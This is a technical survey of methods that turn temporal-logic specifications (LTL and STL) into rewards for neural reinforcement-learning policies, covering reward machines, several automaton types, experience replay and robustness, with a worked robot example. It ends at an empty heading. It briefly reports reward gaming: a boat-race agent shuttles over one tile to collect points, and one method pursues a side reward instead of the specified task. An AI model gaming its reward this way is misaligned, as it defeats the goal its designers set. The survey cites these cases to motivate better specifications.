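# Connecting temporal-logic specifications to continuous neural policies

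## What a temporal-logic specification says and what a neural policy does

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system should behave over time. A specification is a formula in such a language, and each possible course of events either satisfies or violates it. For example, a specification may require that a robot eventually reach its charging station and never enter the stairwell. A neural policy is a neural network that controls the robot. It takes in measurements such as position and speed and outputs an action such as a motor command. Training changes the network's weights, which are real numbers, by small amounts to raise a score. Connecting the two is difficult because a specification gives a single true-or-false result for a whole course of events, while training works best with a number that responds to small changes and is available at every step.

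### Policies and rewards

Most work on the problem models the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and transition probabilities T(s, u, s′), the probability that action u in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The robot's trajectory is the sequence of states and actions s₀, u₀, s₁, u₁ and so on. For a robot on a line, the state may be its position x, and an action may be a step left or right.

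A policy is the rule that chooses the actions. A memoryless policy uses only the present state, while a policy with memory may use the whole history. In a neural policy, the rule is a neural network. A small change in the network's weights normally produces a small change in the action, or in the probability of each action, and training depends on this smoothness.

Reinforcement learning is a way to find a good policy by trial and error when nobody knows the transition probabilities. After each action the environment returns the next state and a reward, which is a number. The learner looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward,

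J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. An action leads with equal chances to a goal state, which pays 1 at every step from then on, or to a dead end, which pays nothing. A policy that takes this action earns γ/(2(1 − γ)) on average, or 4.5 when γ is 0.9.

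Choosing rewards is harder than it looks. Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, describe a simulated boat race in which the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designer wanted the boat to complete laps of the course, but the agent learned to shuttle back and forth over one tile. Jothimurugan and colleagues trace such problems to confusing two roles of a reward function, which has to define the task and also give hints that make it learnable; a logical formula only defines the task.

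### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds its formulas from atomic propositions, which are simple statements about the present state such as "the pole is upright". If p is an atomic proposition, the grammar is

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Xφ | Fφ | Gφ | φ U φ.

The symbols ¬ and ∧ are the ordinary "not" and "and". The other operators concern time, and their meaning refers to an infinite sequence of states:

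- Xφ ("next") holds if φ holds from the next step onwards.
- Fφ ("eventually") holds if φ holds from some step onwards, the present one included.
- Gφ ("always") holds if φ holds from every step onwards.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it.

"From some step onwards" means one evaluates φ on the part of the sequence that begins at that step. If φ is a plain proposition p, only the first state of that part matters, so F p requires only that p be true at least once.

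*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates three standard control tasks into LTL, and these illustrate three of the most common patterns. Balancing a pole on a cart is a safety property, G up (the pole always stays up). Driving an underpowered car to the top of a hill is a reachability property, F goal. Swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is a stability property, FG up (from some moment on, the pendulum is always up). The remaining pattern is recurrence, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses for an office robot that must visit each of two offices infinitely often, GF office₁ ∧ GF office₂. The order of the operators matters, because a pendulum that keeps swinging through the upright position forever satisfies GF up but violates FG up.

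The patterns also differ in whether a finite record can prove or refute them. One fall of the pole refutes G up, but no finite period of balancing proves it. Reaching the goal once proves F goal, which no finite record can refute. A finite record can neither prove nor refute a recurrence or stability property if the events it concerns could still happen or fail to happen. Only formulas such as p ∧ Xp, "p is true now and at the next step", are always decided within a fixed number of steps.

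Alechina and Logan use the "until" operator, U, to specify a proper lap for the boat. Their formula contains G(up → X(¬up U right)), which requires the boat, after it enters the "up" tile, to stay off that tile until it has reached the "right" tile. Moving back and forth over a single tile violates this requirement.

### Signal temporal logic

LTL counts steps and has no numbers in it. Signal temporal logic (STL) puts inequalities such as x ≥ 3 in the place of atomic propositions and attaches time intervals to the operators. F_[c,d] φ holds at time t if φ holds at some time between t + c and t + d, and G_[c,d] φ holds if φ holds throughout that interval. The timed "until", φ U_[c,d] ψ, requires ψ at some moment in the interval and φ at all times between now and that moment. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give an example from circuit testing:

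G(|x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → F_[0,600] G_[0,300] (|x| < 1))).

The signal x must always stay within 6 of zero. Whenever the trigger switches on, x must come closer than 1 to zero within 600 time units and then stay that close for at least 300 time units.

Maler and Ničković evaluate such formulas on signals that have a value at every instant. A learning agent receives its observations at separate moments, so *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) evaluates STL on a sequence of time-stamped states. In both versions, the basic result is true or false. STL also has a graded measure, robustness, which is the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula.

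### The labelling function

The labelling function L connects an LTL formula, which is written in terms of propositions, to an MDP, whose states may include positions and speeds. It maps each state to the set of propositions that are true there, so Yang and colleagues describe it as a classifier. L can be a pair of inequalities when the state is a position, but it may have to be a trained network, with errors of its own, when the state is a camera image.

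L labels each state in a trajectory, and the formula is true or false of the resulting sequence of labels. Because the environment may be random, a policy can produce many different trajectories. The natural measure of its success is the satisfaction probability, the chance that a trajectory satisfies the formula. In the example with the goal and the dead end, the policy that takes the gamble satisfies F goal with probability 0.5. A policy that takes the slower route in the same MDP always reaches the goal eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 1.

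*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) observes that much of the literature treats both the formula and the propositions as given. Some of it does allow for noise in the labels. Treating the propositions as given is a large assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that reward machines, automata that emit rewards, cannot express even simple tasks without an appropriate labelling function.

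### A robot on a line

Take a robot at position x on a line. It must reach x ≥ 3, later reach x ≤ −3, and always keep |x| ≤ 6. Let a mean x ≥ 3, let b mean x ≤ −3, and let h (for "hazard") mean |x| > 6. The specification in LTL is

F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬h.

Suppose the robot produces these six samples:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
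| True propositions | none | none | a | none | none | b |

It is easiest to check the formula from the inside out. The proposition b is true at step 5, so F b is true at every step from 0 to 5. The proposition a is true only at step 2, so a ∧ F b is true only at that step. One such step is enough to make F(a ∧ F b) true at step 0. The largest distance from zero is 4, so h is never true in the table. However, G ¬h also covers every step after the table ends. If the robot stays at −4 forever, the infinite trajectory satisfies the whole formula, but if it later drifts to −6.5, the trajectory violates it.

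Nesting the two F operators fixes the order of the visits. A robot that moves through 0, −2, −4, 1 and 3.5 has been to both sides, so it satisfies F a ∧ F b, but it does not yet satisfy F(a ∧ F b) because it has not returned to the left after reaching the right.

In STL the designer can add deadlines. With samples one second apart, the formula

F_[0,2](x ≥ 3 ∧ F_[0,3](x ≤ −3)) ∧ G_[0,5](|x| ≤ 6)

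is true of the table, since the robot gets to 3.5 after two seconds and to −4 three seconds later. If the second deadline is two seconds instead of three, the formula is false, because at second 4 the robot has only got to −2.

The labels in the table don't record how close the robot is to a threshold. Positions 2.9 and −2.9 are almost six units apart but have the same empty label. If training raises the robot's furthest point from 1 to 2.9, the robot comes much closer to completing the first leg, but the sequence of labels and the verdict stay the same. The label then changes all at once between 2.9 and 3. Over most of the range, the verdict gives no guidance to a learner that adjusts weights in small steps, and near the threshold a small error in measuring x can reverse the verdict.

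### Why the present position is not enough

At x = 0 the correct action depends on the past: the robot should go right if it hasn't yet reached 3, and left if it has. Suppose the robot starts at 0 and moves in unit steps on the whole numbers from −6 to 6, following a memoryless policy with one fixed action for each position. The policy has to send it right at 0, 1 and 2, or it never reaches 3. When the robot returns to 2, the policy sends it right again, so it never reaches −3.

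The argument fails in two cases. First, the six samples in the table never repeat a position, so a fixed list of steps, one per position, could reproduce them exactly if the robot takes large steps and never slips. Second, a memoryless policy that chooses left or right by coin toss, and turns back at ±6, will complete the task with probability 1 given unlimited time, because a random walk between two walls keeps returning to every position. However, it may miss any given deadline, whereas a policy that remembers whether the robot has reached 3 needs nine steps.

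Rewards that depend only on the current state and action have the same problem. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that in a task of going out and coming back, the reward at a place along the path must depend on which leg the agent is completing, which the current state and action don't show. Bozkurt and colleagues note that with such rewards it is sufficient to consider memoryless policies. In a finite MDP, at least one policy that maximizes discounted reward takes a single fixed action in each state. Every policy of that type fails the task in the unit-step world, so whatever rewards the designer assigns to positions and actions, at least one optimal policy violates the formula.

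If the reward is 1 for every step the robot spends at x ≥ 3 or x ≤ −3, the robot will learn to stay on one side instead of visiting both. With γ = 0.9, walking to 3 and staying there gives a return of about 7.29. Walking to 3, then to −3, and staying there gives about 4.60, because the robot gets no reward while it crosses the middle. Rewarding only the first visit to each side would remove the incentive to stay, but the reward would then depend on where the robot has already been, which can't be determined from its current position.

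In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved a more general result about three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they found a task that no reward on states, actions and transitions can capture. One example has two states with two actions in each, which gives four policies, three of them acceptable. Any reward that makes those three optimal also makes the fourth optimal. A suitable reward does exist if the three acceptable policies only have to score higher than the fourth and need not tie with each other. The limits also depend on what counts as the state. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Abel and colleagues later resolved a counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing new states.

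Enlarging the state works for the robot too. Let m be 0 until the robot reaches x ≥ 3, and 1 from then on. A policy that takes (x, m) as input can go right when m = 0 and left when m = 1, with no other memory. If the reward for reaching x ≤ −3 is given only when m = 1, the robot earns it only by making the two visits in the correct order. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) gives the general form of this idea for reward machines, where the reward is Markovian in the combined state of the environment and the machine.

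Deadlines require more memory. Under the STL formula, a robot at x = 0 on its way back also has to know how long ago it reached 3, since that determines how much time it has left. Some researchers give the policy a window of past states instead of a purpose-built memory. Bozkurt and colleagues object that the necessary window depends on the formula's time structure and becomes impractically large for long tasks.

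### Where the problem came from

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic as a tool for proving programs correct, including programs such as operating systems that are not supposed to halt. The paper used only the operators F and G. Its system model covered programs that drive robots, as long as they evolve in discrete steps, but it left out exact timing, such as whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds. Real-time extensions of LTL, such as metric temporal logic, later added exact timing. Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced STL for checking signals rather than training controllers. STL adds inequalities on continuous values to these timed logics.

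Two 2014 papers studied learning from LTL in an MDP with unknown transition probabilities. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) tested its method on a grid world and a simulated traffic network. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) sought a policy whose satisfaction probability is close to the best possible. Both used an automaton that follows the formula to supply the memory that the MDP state lacks. Their MDPs had finitely many states, and their algorithms estimated transition probabilities by counting, without a neural network. Researchers have since developed four main approaches for neural policies and continuous states. The first compiles the formula into an automaton and rewards progress through it. The second uses robustness, a graded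 measure of satisfaction, as the reward. The third gives the network the formula as an input or lets it learn what to remember. The fourth enforces or checks the formula outside the learner. Researchers disagree about whether the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula, whether robustness makes a good reward, and how useful a guarantee is where the labels don't match the continuous world.

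## Compiling the formula into an automaton and rewarding progress

An automaton has a finite set of states and moves between them according to which propositions are true at each step. Its current state records how far a trajectory has got with the task. *Lecture 2*, by Alechina and Logan, lists several programs, including Spot and Owl, that translate temporal-logic formulas into automata, so the designer doesn't have to work out by hand what the policy should remember.

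The best argument for this approach is that the automaton supplies exactly the memory the task needs. If a task can be completed in finitely many steps, two histories lead to the same state of its smallest deterministic automaton exactly when the same continuations would complete the task after either one. The state therefore records everything about the history that still affects whether the formula will be satisfied, and nothing else. When the policy observes this state along with the environment's, the next state and the reward depend only on its current observation and action. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, so standard learning algorithms apply unchanged.

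### The automaton for the robot

The robot's formula, F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬h, needs four states: "nothing reached", "a reached", "done" and "failed". The automaton starts in "nothing reached" and reads the label of each position, beginning with the starting position. The table gives the next state, omitting the case where a and b both hold, since no position on the line is both above 3 and below −3.

| Current state | h | a, no h | b, no h | none |
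|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing reached | failed | a reached | nothing reached | nothing reached |
| a reached | failed | a reached | done | a reached |
| done | failed | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

For the positions 0, 2, 3.5, 1, −2 and −4, the automaton stays in "nothing reached" for two steps, spends three in "a reached" and ends in "done". For 0, −2, −4, 1 and 3.5, which reach the left region first, it ends in "a reached". The automaton can still leave "done" if the trajectory enters the hazard, because G ¬h forbids the hazard forever. A trajectory satisfies the formula if the automaton enters "done" and never leaves it.

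### Running the robot and the automaton together

The product is an MDP whose states are pairs (x, q) of a position and an automaton state. Each step has four parts:

1. The policy observes (x, q) and chooses an action u.
2. The environment moves the robot to x′ with probability T(x, u, x′).
3. The labelling function computes L(x′), the propositions true at x′.
4. The automaton moves to q′ = δ(q, L(x′)), where δ is its transition table, and the policy observes (x′, q′).

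The probability of moving from (x, q) to (x′, q′) is therefore T(x, u, x′) if q′ = δ(q, L(x′)), and 0 otherwise. The learner runs the automaton alongside the environment and updates the automaton's state after every step, so it doesn't need to know T or build the product in advance.

In the unit-step world, with 13 positions from −6 to 6, there are 52 pairs, of which 31 can occur. Suppose the reward is 1 for the step that takes the automaton into "done" and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9. At position 2 with nothing reached, a robot that steps right can finish in seven steps, which gives that step a value of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If it steps left, it needs nine steps, and the value is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. At position 2 once a has been reached, stepping left is better, with a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 against 0.53 for stepping right. The best policy walks right from 0 to 3, then left to −3, in nine steps.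 As Sadigh and colleagues point out, a policy that is memoryless on the product has finite memory in the original environment.

### Reward machines

In this example the reward depends on a transition of the automaton. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a general device of this kind. Given a set P of propositions, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

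- U is a finite set of states and u₀ is the starting state.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U, in which the task ends.
- δᵤ takes a state in U and the set of true propositions and returns the next state, in U or F.
- δᵣ assigns to each state in U a reward function on environment transitions (s, a, s′).

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes a state and the set of true propositions and returns a number. The robot's machine is of this type, with U = {nothing reached, a reached} and F = {done, failed}. It returns 1 for the move from "a reached" to "done" and 0 for every other move. Because it stops at "done", it doesn't check whether the robot keeps within 6 afterwards. It therefore expresses the formula in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite trajectories, which suits tasks that run in episodes.

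Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an MDP with a reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary MDP over pairs ⟨s, u⟩, in which each policy has the same expected discounted return as in the original. An algorithm guaranteed to find optimal policies in finite MDPs therefore finds them here too. But the policies are optimal only for the reward, so the designer still has to choose numbers that reflect the formula. Alechina and Logan suggest −∞ for failure, which rules out any avoidable risk. But if every policy has some chance of failing, all of them have an expected return of −∞, and careful policies score no better than careless ones.

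### Tasks without an end

An office robot that must visit two rooms infinitely often never reaches a terminal state. Such tasks can be expressed with a Büchi automaton, which marks some of its states as accepting and accepts a trajectory if the trajectory takes it to an accepting state infinitely often. The four-state automaton already fits this definition, with "done" as its accepting state.

A deterministic automaton has only one next state for each state and label. No deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes FG y, "from some moment on, always y". Suppose one did. If y holds at every step, the automaton must eventually visit an accepting state. If y then fails for one step and holds again, the automaton must eventually visit an accepting state again. Repeating this forever produces a trajectory that the automaton accepts, because it visits accepting states infinitely often, but that violates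 FG y, because y fails infinitely often.

Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues turned each pair into a reward function that is positive in Gᵢ, negative in Bᵢ and zero elsewhere. They trained one policy per pair and then checked which policies satisfied the formula. Their theorem stated that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then maximizing the reward for at least one pair finds such a policy, provided the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty in Bᵢ is large enough.

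Hahn, Perez and colleagues refuted the theorem in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. The action "rest" keeps it in place, and "go" moves it to its row neighbour with probability p or its column neighbour with probability 1 − p. The formula is (FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b, where g₀ holds in the starting cell's row neighbour, g₁ in its column neighbour and b in the opposite corner. An agent that goes once and then always rests satisfies the formula with probability 1.

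The reward for g₀ leads to a different policy. If the agent lands in the g₁ cell, it can earn the positive reward only by leaving again, which risks the forbidden corner. Let V be its best chance of reaching the g₀ cell from the start. It gets there directly with probability p. With probability (1 − p)² it lands in the g₁ cell and then returns safely to the start, so

V = p + (1 − p)²V, which gives V = 1/(2 − p).

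The same reasoning for g₁ gives 1/(1 + p). With p = ½, both policies fail one time in three on a task that a simple policy always completes. This happens because the designer has to choose the pair before the agent knows where it will land.

### Choosing when to commit

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). An LDBA has an initial part and a deterministic part, which contains all the accepting states. The agent decides when to jump from the initial part to the deterministic part, and a jump doesn't read a label. In the construction from *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, a jump is a guess about which subformulas of the form Gφ will eventually hold, and the deterministic part checks the guess.

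Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give the LDBA for FG y. It has three states:

- State 0 is the starting state. The automaton stays there whatever the label, unless the agent jumps to state 1.
- State 1 is accepting. The automaton stays there as long as y is true and moves to state 2 as soon as y is false.
- State 2 is a sink, which the automaton never leaves.

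In the product, the jump is an extra action, available only in state 0, that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. Jumping commits the agent to staying in y from then on.

Suppose the robot on a line moves in unit steps and must eventually settle at x ≥ 3, so that y means x ≥ 3. If it jumps to state 1 at x = 1, its next position is at most 2 and the automaton falls into the sink. If it jumps at x = 2 and then steps right, the next label belongs to x = 3 and the automaton stays in state 1. A robot that jumps too early can't undo the jump, even if it later settles at x ≥ 3. A robot that settles there without ever jumping also satisfies the formula, but the automaton remains in state 0 and never accepts. A run can therefore satisfy the formula without being accepted in the product, although every accepted run satisfies it. For the type of LDBA that Hahn and colleagues use,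 however, some policy on the product is accepted with the highest satisfaction probability possible in the original MDP.

In the four-cell grid, the agent can now wait to see where it lands before it commits to g₀ or g₁. Hahn and colleagues also had to change the reward, because an equal reward for every accepting visit can favour a risky policy that makes such visits more often. They tested the method on 21 finite models with at most 122 states, and a model checker with full access to each model confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the learner computed.

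With continuous actions, a jump doesn't fit the usual form of a neural policy, which draws its action from a Gaussian distribution. Voloshin and colleagues have the policy first sample whether to jump, with a probability it learns. If it doesn't jump, it draws a motor command from the Gaussian.

An LDBA does not express preferences among trajectories that satisfy the formula. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) attaches rewards to the transitions of a Büchi automaton and gives acceptance priority over the discounted reward. For example, suppose an office robot must deliver both mail and coffee, but should preferably fetch the mail first so that the coffee stays hot. The accepting states express the requirement to deliver both, and the rewards the preferred order.

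### Sparse rewards and three remedies

A reward that arrives only at an accepting state gives an untrained policy very little to learn from. In the unit-step world, a robot that moves left or right with equal probability at each step and turns back at ±6 needs 117 steps on average to complete the two visits, while the best policy needs nine. In larger environments, random exploration may never complete the task.

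Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for a transition from automaton state u to u′, where Φ assigns a number to each state. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, except for the starting state's, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Alechina and Logan describe how to compute Φ by treating the reward machine as a small MDP. For the robot with γ = 0.9, this can give Φ = 0.9 for "nothing reached", 1 for "a reached" and 0 for the two terminal states. The shaped reward is then −0.09 for a step that stays in "nothing reached", −0.1 for one that stays in "a reached", 0 for advancing, and −0.9 or −1 for failing. The learner now gets a signal at every step, but the signal is the same everywhere within one automaton state, so it doesn't reflect that x = 2 is closer to the goal than x = −6.

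A second remedy, counterfactual experience, reuses each step the agent takes. Suppose the robot moves from −2 to −3 before it has ever been on the right. The step earns nothing because the automaton is in "nothing reached", but it would have earned 1 if the automaton had been in "a reached". Toro Icarte and colleagues add a copy of the step to the training data for every state of the automaton, recomputing the reward and the automaton's next state. The copies are valid data because the automaton's state doesn't affect how the robot moves. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use experience from other policies, such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. Alechina and Logan conclude that the copies can greatly reduce the experience needed for tasks with many subtasks, based on experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, including one with continuous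 motion among bouncing balls.

Voloshin and colleagues extended the idea to LDBAs, under the name LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER). For Q-learning, LCER also adds a copy for every possible jump. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's weights directly, need whole trajectories, so for these LCER relabels a trajectory from each possible starting state of the automaton and inserts jumps at each possible time. LCER sped up learning in four of five experiments. In the fifth, where a simulated car had to drive round a circular track, the version without LCER did about as well. The team judged the final policies by looking at their trajectories, because measuring satisfaction probability in continuous spaces remains an open problem.

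LCER still gives a reward only at accepting states. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CyclER, which rewards partial progress towards them. CyclER first searches the automaton for every path, without detours, from the start to an accepting state or from one accepting state to the next. When the agent reaches an accepting state or the episode ends, CyclER scores the steps since the last accepting visit against each path. A step that makes one of a path's n transitions earns 1/n. CyclER then uses the rewards from the path with the highest total.

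One of their tasks is to keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding blue. In their example, the agent has visited red and then green. The automaton has three paths to its accepting state:

- All three colours at once: no transition made, total 0.
- Red, then yellow and green together: one of two transitions made, total ½.
- Red, then green, then yellow: two of three transitions made, total ⅔.

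CyclER selects the last of these and gives a reward of ⅓ for each of the two visits. It rewards each transition only once between accepting visits, so the agent can't collect rewards by repeating an easy part of the task. To keep the reward Markovian, the policy has to observe which transitions it has already made. A variant of CyclER also rewards movement towards the next transition, using a graded measure of how close that transition's condition is to being true.

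Shah and colleagues tested CyclER on tasks that combine a formula with a second reward, such as a bonus for entering certain regions. In FlatWorld, a point moving in the plane repeats the colour task above. In ZonesEnv, a simulated robot with lidar keeps visiting four coloured zones, and in ButtonsEnv a robot keeps pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. TLTL and BHNR are earlier rewards based on graded satisfaction. The table gives the average number of visits to an accepting state per trajectory.

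| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| LCER | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LCER without the second reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LCER learned to collect the second reward rather than satisfy the formula. In FlatWorld it collected 103.4 of that reward, against CyclER's 45.3. Removing the second reward helped LCER only a little, so that reward explains only part of why LCER did worse than CyclER on the formula. In ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv, CyclER used its variant with graded measures, which LCER lacked. TLTL and BHNR also used graded measures but never completed either task. Two visits in a finite run show that the policy can repeat the task, but they don't establish how likely it is to keep doing so forever.

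CyclER also depends on λ, the weight of the formula's reward relative to the second reward. In FlatWorld, policies trained with λ = 100 never reached an accepting state. With λ = 300 they averaged 2.0 visits, while the second reward fell from 62.7 to 37.2. Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the formula take priority, provided there is a gap in value between policies that are best for the formula and all others. In practice they tune λ, because the size of this gap is usually unknown.

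### Arithmetic conditions in the formula

The automaton reads propositions such as a and b, and a programmer normally writes separate code to decide when they are true. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, put the conditions into the formula itself. In their example, a warehouse robot must come within a distance r of an object, (x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r², and check that the object's identifier is "H123" and its weight is below 10. A general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic constraints acts as the labelling function by evaluating these conditions at each step, though it still needs the positions and weights as numbers. The translation replaces each condition with a letter and builds an ordinary finite automaton from the result. To keep the logic manageable, Olivieri and colleagues leave out conditions that compare a variable's present value with its next one.

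Writing the goal in the same variables as the state allows the use of hindsight experience replay, an existing method for sparse rewards. When a trajectory misses its goal, the method copies the trajectory, replaces the goal with the state the agent did reach, and recomputes the rewards, so the copy serves as an example of success. Olivieri and colleagues first relabel each trajectory with every automaton state, then apply hindsight replay to the real and relabelled versions.

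They compared the methods on four tasks in which a simulated car drives to points in a parking lot, with 20 training runs per method. Learning directly on the product failed completely on the harder tasks. Relabelling helped when the automaton was large, and hindsight replay helped most when the goal was hard to find. Combining the two was best or close to best on every task, and was the only method that learned the hardest one. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, by Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, extends reward machines to STL, which can express real-time deadlines that LTLf cannot.

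### Monitors that can count

A finite automaton can't count without limit. It can require three visits to the right followed by three to the left, but it can't require any number of visits to the right followed by the same number to the left. Alechina and Logan describe extensions that add a stack or counters to a reward machine. With two counters, the machine can express any task that a Turing machine can.

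*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language designed for checking running software. Its monitors can store values in variables and use them later. In one experiment on a grid of letters, the agent read a number N at A and then had to visit B, C and finally D, with N visits to D. The agent learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. The rival method, an automaton with counters, failed for N above 3 because Donnelly and colleagues had defined its inputs only up to 3. The experiment therefore shows that variables save the designer from listing every case, but it is weaker evidence of which method learns better. For N up to 3, the version of the rival method with counterfactual experience learned faster.

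Another of their experiments tests whether it helps to show the policy its progress through the task. With N fixed at 1, agents that saw the monitor's state learned the task, while an earlier system that gave rewards from the same specification but hid the monitor's state did not learn it reliably.

Stored values can give the monitor infinitely many states, in which case the usual convergence guarantees for tabular learning no longer hold. Donnelly and colleagues kept the number of states finite in their experiments and did not test neural policies.

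### The size of the automaton

Translating LTLf to a reward machine is double-exponential in the worst case, as Alechina and Logan note, and the product grows with the reward machine. Translating LTL to an LDBA has the same worst case. A formula of length n can produce on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5.

Short formulas can also produce large automata. If a robot has to visit ten places once each in any order, the automaton needs a separate state for each set of places the robot may have visited so far, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets. CyclER would have to list at least one path for each of the 3.6 million possible orders. Requiring the robot to visit the same ten places infinitely often takes only about ten states, because the automaton can check for the places in a fixed order and still accept every trajectory that keeps returning to all of them.

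The automata in published experiments are much smaller than the worst case. The largest automaton in Hahn and colleagues' 21 models had 25 states. A neural policy doesn't need a table of every pair in the product, but it still has to learn what to do in each automaton state. Counterfactual replay also copies every step for each automaton state. A new formula requires a new automaton and usually retraining, which is one reason some researchers give the network the formula itself or let it learn a substitute for the automaton.

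## Using the degree of satisfaction as the reward

If a task requires x ≥ 3, a reward for progress through an automaton is the same at x = −6 as at x = 2. An STL formula contains the inequality itself, so the reward can reflect that the robot falls short by 9 at the first position and by 1 at the second. Robustness combines such margins into one number for the whole formula, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

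Using this number as the reward means the designer doesn't have to invent milestones or bonuses, because the formula already defines the task and its robustness indicates how close a failed attempt came. Training also continues past bare success, because a larger positive value means that the trajectory can withstand larger disturbances. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, on a small grid where an agent had to keep returning to two regions every two time steps. After 2,000 training episodes each, a policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of test runs, against 73.2% for one trained on the true-or-false verdict. The true-or-false reward was the same for a near miss as for any other failure, so that learner had to search more or less at random until it succeeded.

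### Computing robustness

The definition follows the structure of the formula. At time t:

- x ≥ c has robustness xₜ − c, and x ≤ c has robustness c − xₜ.
- ¬φ has the robustness of φ with its sign reversed.
- φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two robustness values, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- G_[a,b] φ has the minimum robustness of φ between t + a and t + b, and F_[a,b] φ has the maximum.
- For φ U_[a,b] ψ, take each moment t′ in the interval and find the smaller of two numbers: the robustness of ψ at t′ and the lowest robustness of φ from t to t′. The result is the largest value over all t′.

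The degree of satisfaction of a conjunction is the minimum over its parts, because all of them must hold. For "eventually", it is the maximum over time, since the condition only has to hold once. If the result is exactly 0, the trajectory lies on the boundary between satisfying and violating the specification, and definitions differ on whether that counts as success.

The running example has the formula F_[0,2](x ≥ 3 ∧ F_[0,3](x ≤ −3)) ∧ G_[0,5](\|x\| ≤ 6). Its three inequalities have these margins:

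| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| x − 3 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| −3 − x | −3 | −5 | −6.5 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 − \|x\| | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

At second 2 the robot is 0.5 past the right-hand threshold, and its best left-hand margin over the next three seconds is 1. The conjunction inside the outer F takes the smaller of these, so its robustness at second 2 is 0.5. The same calculation gives −3 at second 0 and −1 at second 1, and the outer F takes the largest of the three, 0.5. The "always" part has robustness 2, so the whole formula has robustness 0.5. The robot would still satisfy the formula if any or all of its positions shifted by less than 0.5.

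Robustness also gives different scores to failures that are identical in LTL. If the rest of the trip goes well, a robot that gets only as far right as 1 scores −2, and one that reaches 2.9 scores −0.1.

The best possible score is 1.5. At a right-hand turning point p, the robot is p − 3 past the threshold and 6 − p short of the hazard. These margins add up to 3, so the smaller is at most 1.5, which the robot achieves at p = 4.5. By symmetry, the best turning point on the left is −4.5. Moving between these points means covering nine units in three seconds, a speed no higher than that of the robot's fastest step in the table.

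### Turning robustness into step-by-step rewards

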